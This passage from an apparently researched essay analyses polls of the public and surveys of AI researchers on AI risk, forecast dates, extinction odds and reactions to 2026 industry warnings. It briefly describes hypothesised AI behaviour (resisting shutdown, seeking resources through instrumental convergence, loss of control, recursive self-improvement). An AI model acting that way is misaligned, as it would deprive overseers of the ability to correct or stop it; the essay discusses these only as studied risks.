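| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The overall figure has hardly changed since. In August 2025, White House officials declared that forecasts of imminent AGI had been wrong. If this calmed the public, the effect had faded by June 2026 or was too small for Pew to detect. However, Pew's question is about daily life, and a person could worry less about superintelligence but still be just as concerned about chatbots in schools.

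Although the average held steady between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Over the second half of that period, a Republican president and his advisers promoted AI and played down its dangers. The drop among conservative Republicans is what one would expect if reassurance works on people who trust the speaker, as it seems to have done among Sean Hannity's viewers early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But Republicans may simply have adopted their party's position on a new subject, as voters often do, and the officials seldom said that the danger was far off. Reassurance also cannot explain why liberals became more concerned, unless they were reacting against the people who offered it.

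Questions about extinction show a similar split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI wiping out humanity. In the latest figures, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned. Conservatives became less concerned about AI in daily life, but their concern about extinction barely changed.

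Worry about extinction has not risen steadily. A YouGov poll of 1,110 adults in November and December 2024 found only 36% concerned, as MarketingProfs reported. In 2023, more than 40% of both liberals and conservatives had been concerned, so concern probably fell after the first wave of public warnings that year. It then rose during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). The simpler explanation for the fall is that the subject left the news, though reassurance could also have caused it.

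Fears about work and the environment have grown more clearly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports for Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published this on 15 September, so few, if any, of its interviews can have taken place after Anthropic's warnings. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that an Associated Press and NORC poll found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

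There is less evidence that the events of July and September changed anyone's mind about the larger danger. Although 69% told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was about as large, the margin on the change is about four points, so opinion may not have changed.

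When Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in the autumn. The two pollsters use different questions and samples, so the lower figure is not evidence that concern fell, but there is no sign of a surge either.

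By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid increase in concern. In the Economist/YouGov poll it reports, conducted between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. SmarterArticles says of the Politico poll that belief in the danger "rose on cue", but gives no earlier result for the same question, so the figure could have been 63% in June too.

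The questions whose answers barely changed were about daily life and society today. A warning about extinction within a decade is unlikely to change what people think of AI in their daily lives this month. To measure the effect of September properly, a pollster would have to repeat a summer question about extinction word for word.

### Using AI while worrying about it

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, and nearly one in four uses them every day, according to Tynes (2026), in *Pew*. The public became no less concerned about AI over those two years, although commentators often treat the popularity of chatbots as proof that people do not mean what they tell pollsters.

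Young adults use AI more than their elders, and their opinion of it has worsened the most. In June 2026, 55% of people aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 47% in 2025 and 31% in 2021. Fox News found a similar combination of use and concern among registered voters in December 2025, when 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years, and 48% used it at least once a month, up six points since June 2025.

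This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which half an hour of using ChatGPT made British adults less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Both results could be right, because a pleasant half-hour may calm someone briefly, while over years of use the same person may learn how quickly AI is improving and which parts of her job it can do.

Older surveys also found more worry about extinction among people familiar with AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and people who never used them were less concerned. In late 2024, the share who were concerned was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36% overall. Neither poll proves that using AI causes worry, since people who already take AI seriously may be more inclined to try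 it. Self-reported knowledge may also be unreliable. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues concluded from a July survey of 5,154 adults that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge.

Protest would be a better sign of alarm than giving up a chatbot, because protesters target the companies and the government. SmarterArticles notes that only about 300 people joined a march past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, which one organiser described as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march was more than six months before the September warnings, so its turnout can't show that people ignored them. But Britons already said they were worried in February, and 300 is a very small turnout for a city of nine million.

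### Britain

British polls show a similar pattern to American ones. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 British adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Three-quarters were, including 29% who were very concerned. The total was close to Quinnipiac's 73% in the United States, but the share who were very concerned was nine points lower. The British poll came nine months before the Anthropic warnings, and Britons may also be less inclined to choose the strongest answer. After the warnings, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

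King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found in May that seven in ten British people were worried about AI's economic effects. Half expected those effects to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought AI would cause civil unrest.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (July 2026) reported that 42% of Britons deliberately limited how much AI they used, mostly for privacy and security reasons. These are different concerns from the one Harris had in mind.

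### When the public expects human-level AI

Being told that there is plenty of time can keep people calm only if they believe that advanced AI is far away, and many do not. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median American saw a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) cites a poll in which 47% of Britons thought AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 49% a year earlier.

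If Americans really gave even odds of such machines within ten years, then Ng's talk of hundreds of years and LeCun's talk of decades had not convinced them. They still seem to have been calm in 2018, which counts against the idea that the public is calm mainly because it is told the machines are far off.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Many people answer "about 50%" when they have no idea, and a median of 54% is suspiciously close to that. An early date may not frighten someone who imagines a helpful robot. Reassurance could also have affected officials and scientists, and a survey of the general public would hardly detect that.

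Public beliefs about whether such AI will ever exist are no firmer than beliefs about when it will arrive. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that a majority of Americans expected companies to develop superhuman AI. In the same month, 61% told YouGov that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. People who sincerely believe it never will don't need a distant date to calm them. But since the two polls found opposite majorities, many people must have been answering a question they had not thought about before.

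A better test would compare the worries of people who expect advanced AI soon with those of people who expect it later. If both groups worried equally, the expected timing would seem to matter little to the public. If those who expect it soon worried more, talk of AI being far off might be helping to keep the others calm, but it may also be that anxious people simply expect bad things sooner.

The nearest existing evidence is about the end of humanity from any cause. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% within the next millennium. So about a third thought humanity would quite possibly end, but not in the next ten years, which is the belief that reassurance about timing encourages. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about extinction within 10 years and within 50, and about their worries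 over AI. Comparing worry between respondents who saw a danger within 10 years and those who saw one only within 50 would be an easy way to learn whether a more distant date goes with less concern.

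## Surveys of AI researchers on dates, odds and urgency

AI researchers, like most people, have to guess when advanced AI will arrive, but they know the technology better, and reassurances about timing often rest on their authority. Etzioni's poll asked AI fellows a single question about dates. Other surveys have also asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is and how urgently people should work to prevent it.

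The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran an influential early poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were the dates Ord quoted, 2040 overall and 2050 among leading researchers. The poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied. Many of the other respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they already took an unusual interest in the question.

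### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed ordinary AI researchers four times, putting nearly identical questions to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the second and third. The fourth is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

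| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

The 2059 date comes from AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060.

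In 2016 researchers thought that HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) was 45 years away, and in 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. Eight years had passed, so researchers had moved their predicted date 19 years earlier, mostly between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, and public concern in Pew's polls jumped. Concern did not rise when the researchers' date moved another five years earlier in 2024. The public and the researchers probably both reacted to ChatGPT, and few people outside the field would have noticed the later change in a forecast.

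By 2023, researchers' forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that the 2016 survey had asked about. The 2023 respondents nevertheless thought that 33 of 39 tasks would probably be feasible within ten years. One exception was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of well-known open problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove in November 2026, is a Millennium Prize problem, so the more cautious experts expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. They may still be right about physical work, such as installing the wiring in a house, which the 2023 respondents also thought was more than ten years away.

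### Turning many forecasts into one date

Individual forecasts differ enormously, so the published date depends on how AI Impacts combines them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve F gives that person's probability that HLMI will exist by any year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

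F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n.

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast would give even odds of HLMI within 20 years, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Using the middle answer instead of the average would lower the chance to 40% and make the even-odds date later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require such judgements. A typical researcher would therefore not necessarily say 2042 if asked.

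An averaged forecast includes the chance of an early arrival, which a single date leaves out. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If preparing for HLMI takes four years or more, those figures imply at least a 10% risk that even people who started immediately would be late.

The form of the question matters more than the method of averaging. Half of the respondents are given years and asked for probabilities, and the other half are given probabilities and asked for years. In 2023 the even-odds date was 34 years away for those given years and 17 years away for those given probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the change between 2022 and 2023. That change is probably real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both rounds, and even the later of the two 2023 estimates was earlier than the combined estimate for 2022.

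### Why occupations seem to take 56 years longer than tasks

In every round, AI Impacts has also asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the even-odds date for this was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. If respondents took the definitions literally, the two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks. For both questions, AI Impacts also tells respondents to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

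Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a ban might give a later date for occupations. Also, before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and even harder jobs to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads only the words "every task".

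A third method supports the earlier date. In the survey, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for tasks than to the 93-year forecast for occupations. But this assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress already made, which was not true of driverless cars.

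Someone could quote 2098 to reassure the public or 2042 to alarm it. A person who is 40 today would be 56 in 2042 and 112 in 2098. Neither date is a forecast of the superintelligence that Harris talked about, which could come well after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

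### Who answered, and who did not

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in such places. The results therefore probably give too little weight to the people who know most about unreleased models.

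With a 10% response rate, nine out of ten opinions are missing. About 51% of the 2024 respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similar. If the share among the people who did not reply is x, the share among everyone invited is

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × x.

This comes to 51% if the researchers who didn't reply think the same as those who did, but only 23% if the share among them is 20%. The survey's value therefore depends on why people didn't reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had never opened the questionnaire. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests instead that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go.

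AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly convincing answer to the commenter, based mostly on the 2023 round. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention danger. AI Impacts also paid people to take part, so that it would not hear only from enthusiasts. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

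Grace and colleagues also compared people who replied with people who did not. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher odds of extinction, so more replies from them would have made the results more alarming. These checks can detect a bias linked to sex or education, but not one linked to opinions that nobody recorded. Such a bias could be larger in the next round, when the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

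Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has come to see AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. The wording of the questions and the replies from uninterested researchers are better evidence of whether the survey exaggerates than anyone's motives are, and they suggest that any exaggeration is moderate.

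### The odds of extinction

The survey's general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. From 2023 to 2024, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because some people give very high odds. The question covers more than deaths, since a future in which everyone lives comfortably under machines they cannot control might count.

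The median doubled, but this could have happened with few people changing their minds, because many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% gave odds of about 10% or more, and the median would have doubled if another three or four in every hundred had done the same. The modest increase in the mean is a better measure of the change.

The form of the question also affects the odds. One AI Impacts question asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, respondents gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. This was just over half the 16.2% they gave on the general question, even though assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, make an extremely bad outcome more likely. Respondents apparently assign less probability to the worst outcome when they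 must also assign probabilities to four others.

A narrower version of the extinction question asked only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI. The median answer in 2023 was 10%, twice that of the general question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, and chance could explain much of the difference, but odds this unstable are rough impressions rather than measurements.

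Other samples of experts have given lower odds. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters. In another 2022 survey, 36% of the computational linguists who responded agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though only about 5% of the people it targeted took part.

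The experts disagree too much to say precisely how afraid the public should be, but hardly any of the groups surveyed put the danger near zero. Grace says that if nobody who worked in AI were worried about extinction, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Her survey shows that some of them are worried, even if its exact percentages are unreliable.

### Important, but not more urgent

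In 2024, 72% of the researchers surveyed said society should give AI safety research more or much more priority than it had. The survey defined this as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so a respondent could have had biased hiring software in mind. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defined safety just as broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Of the machine learning researchers who responded, 68% wanted safety to have more priority. Neither survey required respondents to say what should have less priority.

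Researchers express less urgency about the more specific danger that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about this problem. In 2023, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

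This answer is close to the view that the danger can wait, but the survey had no question about reasons. Some respondents may have thought there was plenty of time. Others may have agreed with Ord that early research tends to address the wrong problem, or have thought that nobody yet knew how to make progress. A researcher who considers his own subject equally valuable today would also give this answer, even if he took Russell's seriously.

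If timing reassurances work on researchers, those who expect HLMI soon should want more safety research than those who expect it late. A direct test would compare each person's date with the same person's answer on safety. The four rounds offer only an indirect one:

| Period | HLMI date moved earlier by | Rise in share wanting more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2 years | 19 points |
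| 2022 to 2024 | 17 years | 4 points |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' support for safety research rose even though the forecast date hardly moved, so something other than timing must have changed their minds. Arguments about AI safety had spread through the field in those years, and researchers had seen AI cause real problems such as discrimination. When the forecast date later moved a great deal, support barely rose.

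The question asks about priority relative to the present, which makes answers from different years hard to compare. Governments and companies spent far more on safety in 2024 than in 2016, so a researcher who wanted "more" in both years wanted a larger total in 2024. Shorter timelines may also have kept support for "more" from falling as spending grew.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the average chance they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

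Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did and gave higher odds of extinction or disempowerment. This fits the idea that people worry more when they expect HLMI sooner, but the two groups may differ in many other ways, so the earlier dates may not explain the higher odds.

The respondents disagreed about slowing down. AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% chose a slower one. In 2024, each side had 34%. The share who wanted progress to be much slower rose from 5% to 9%, so people who already preferred a slower pace may have hardened their views. By the end of 2024, respondents were giving sooner dates and higher odds, but most still did not favor slowing down.

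### Other samples and other questions

AI researchers mention existential risk far less often when surveys let them name their own worries than when surveys ask about it directly. Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern, Portfolio reports. Polls of the public show a similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers.

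The 3% and the 51% who gave odds of at least 10% can both be accurate. Someone who puts extinction at 10% and a flood of fake news at 100% may reasonably name the fake news first. The open question allowed only one main concern, so it measured priorities, while AI Impacts measured beliefs about likelihood. The London survey's response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which also criticises the choice of people invited. AI Impacts ran a competing survey, but the low response rate still weakens the case that the London survey represents the whole field. The survey's size doesn't fix this, because more replies reduce random error but not bias.

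In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents also knew least about such ideas, though the sample is too small to represent the profession. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

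In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median odds as everyone else. This seems to contradict Field, but people can think about the effects of AI for years without coming across the term "instrumental convergence", and being concerned about a risk is different from assigning it a probability.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Late in 2025, the experts judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical countermeasures, five risks still exceeded 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and inequality and unemployment.

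Those odds seem far higher than AI Impacts' figures, but they concern much smaller disasters. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion. The odds cover only five years, so these experts do not think that serious harm from AI is decades away, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

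Some surveys recruit people because of their views or their position. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. People who devote their careers to preventing a disaster tend to think it more likely than others do, so these figures represent only the movement's leaders. The Harvard audience that came to hear Nate Soares was also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives this as one likely reason why the audience's odds were so much higher than those of AI researchers.

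The news site Cybernews ran a more recent survey, the smallest of the general ones. It questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Among respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, yet 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 respondents (18%) must therefore have thought that AGI required a breakthrough and also that it already existed or would within five years. They could agree with LeCun that current methods are not enough without expecting a long wait.

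Nearly 40% of this group wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in what may be the same survey favoured slowing or stopping. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% preferred a slower pace. The hacking of Hugging Face and the September warnings came between the two surveys and may have changed opinions. But with 103 respondents the margin of error is about ten points, and the surveys asked different questions and recruited respondents differently.

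### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, questions the same experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute can therefore track how individuals' views change, whereas AI Impacts surveys a new set of authors each time. The panel also includes superforecasters, and the institute asks the public the same questions. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century".

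In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually say that each had come closest to the truth. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It changed its report after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

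The distinction can be large. The average answer would be 23% if every expert were certain that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario, but also certain that 23% of the panel will say it was reached. The average would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel agrees it was reached. A policymaker should respond very differently to these two cases, but the original answers don't show which one holds.

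### Experts expect more and worry less

The panel's experts expected faster progress than the public did in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives estimates of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

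In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, however, Americans expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did. The software question specifies one ability and a success rate, while the HLMI question leaves respondents to imagine much more. The public may expect robots like those in films too early and programs that can do a day's coding too late.

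Pew's paired surveys, published in 2025, put the same questions to the American public and to American AI experts, most of whom Pew found through AI conferences:

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

The experts tend to expect faster progress than the public does, yet they are much less concerned. If distance in time were the main thing keeping people calm, the experts should be more concerned. This is weak evidence against Harris's suggestion about distant dates, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The experts chose to work on AI, earn their living from it, and are less likely to lose from it. Pew also asked them about AI in daily life, and their answers may have little to do with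 what they expect from superintelligence.

Although the experts felt positive about AI, 56% of them worried more about the government regulating it too little than too much, as did 58% of the public in the same surveys. How someone feels about AI is therefore a poor predictor of what they want the government to do about it.

### Why stated odds do not measure emotion

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may worry about it often or never think about it again after the survey. The clearest evidence is a result that AI Impacts uses to defend its sample. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, and had discussed them a few times at most, still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. They were estimating an answer to an unfamiliar question, so they can't have been reporting a fear they lived with.

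The survey's respondents also rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. In 2024, 83% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals and 43% for such an AI causing a catastrophe. They were judging how much concern would be fitting, which a person can do without feeling any. Grace and colleagues add that a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers do not show which reason respondents had in mind.

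The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the 2023 results contradictory. He wrote that he would be extremely concerned if he thought there was a 10% chance of extinction from AI, and that he is. In 2024 about 51% gave odds of 10% or more, while 57% thought that an AI catastrophe caused by bad goals deserved less than substantial concern. If both groups of respondents represent the same population, at least 8% must hold both views. These people may not be contradicting themselves. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus could give high odds of extinction without being worried about the AI's goals, and someone who expects the disaster after 2054 could report little concern because the question covered only 30 years.

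Researchers who see a chance of disaster can also be hopeful. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues cite another survey from that year, in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and sees a 5% chance that it kills everyone has reasons for both excitement and dread, and those odds don't determine which feeling will be stronger on an ordinary working day.

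In 2023, 55% of surveyed researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so roughly one in eight or more must have done both.

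## What AI researchers and company staff say about their own reactions

Experts who seem calm about AI risk may feel little, or they may feel a good deal and keep it to themselves. Interviews, resignation statements and public posts are better evidence of which is true than the odds experts give in surveys.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Stanford researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that developers may fail to give a very capable AI the goals they intend, and that such an AI would have reasons to resist being switched off, whatever its goals. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates, reports that about 75% of the researchers thought very general AI would arrive eventually and 22% thought it never would. They were split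 on whether each argument was sound. Those who disagreed with the arguments often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or would catch them in testing.

Few of these researchers seem to have been hiding fear. They had reasons for not being afraid, or had not thought much about the subject, and only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They were calm because they were not convinced of the risk, whereas Harris is convinced of it but feels nothing.

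### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, both say they once thought AI smarter than people was a long way off. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. Bengio said in a TED talk that researchers had expected it in "decades or centuries", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

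Both men began to warn the public after their timelines shortened. This is better evidence than Tristan Harris's memory of 2015 that distant dates keep people calm, because both men knew the field as well as anyone. But they shortened their timelines because of language models, which also gave them an idea of what advanced AI might be like, and either change could have alarmed them. Bengio has also suggested that researchers have a motive to stay calm, because it is painful to accept that their life's work might do great harm.

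In a June 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said that he could see the threat intellectually but had not come to terms with it emotionally. He was 77 and not worried for himself, but he did not like to think about what might happen to his children. Harris reported a similar reaction in 2016, though someone who avoids a thought because it is unpleasant is probably not indifferent to it.

### The warnings of September 2026

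On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces almost all of his thread, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

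According to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger replied to the post about private fear 83 minutes later. He wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed, gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He later added that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow.

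On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate the odds. He had previously told CNN that anyone who gives such odds is "really just making a wild guess".

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week. A day later he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well.

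Dario Amodei responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Later that day, Altman and Musk said they agreed, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that these statements all came within nine hours. By then, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help slow automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

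Some of what the executives said in September reflected a change of mind over several months rather than a sudden confession of long-held feelings. Amodei wrote that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he now considered the situation "totally different". In June, Anthropic had also called for slowing or suspending development, and in July Altman had said that developers might need to tap the brakes.

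### Those who rejected the warnings

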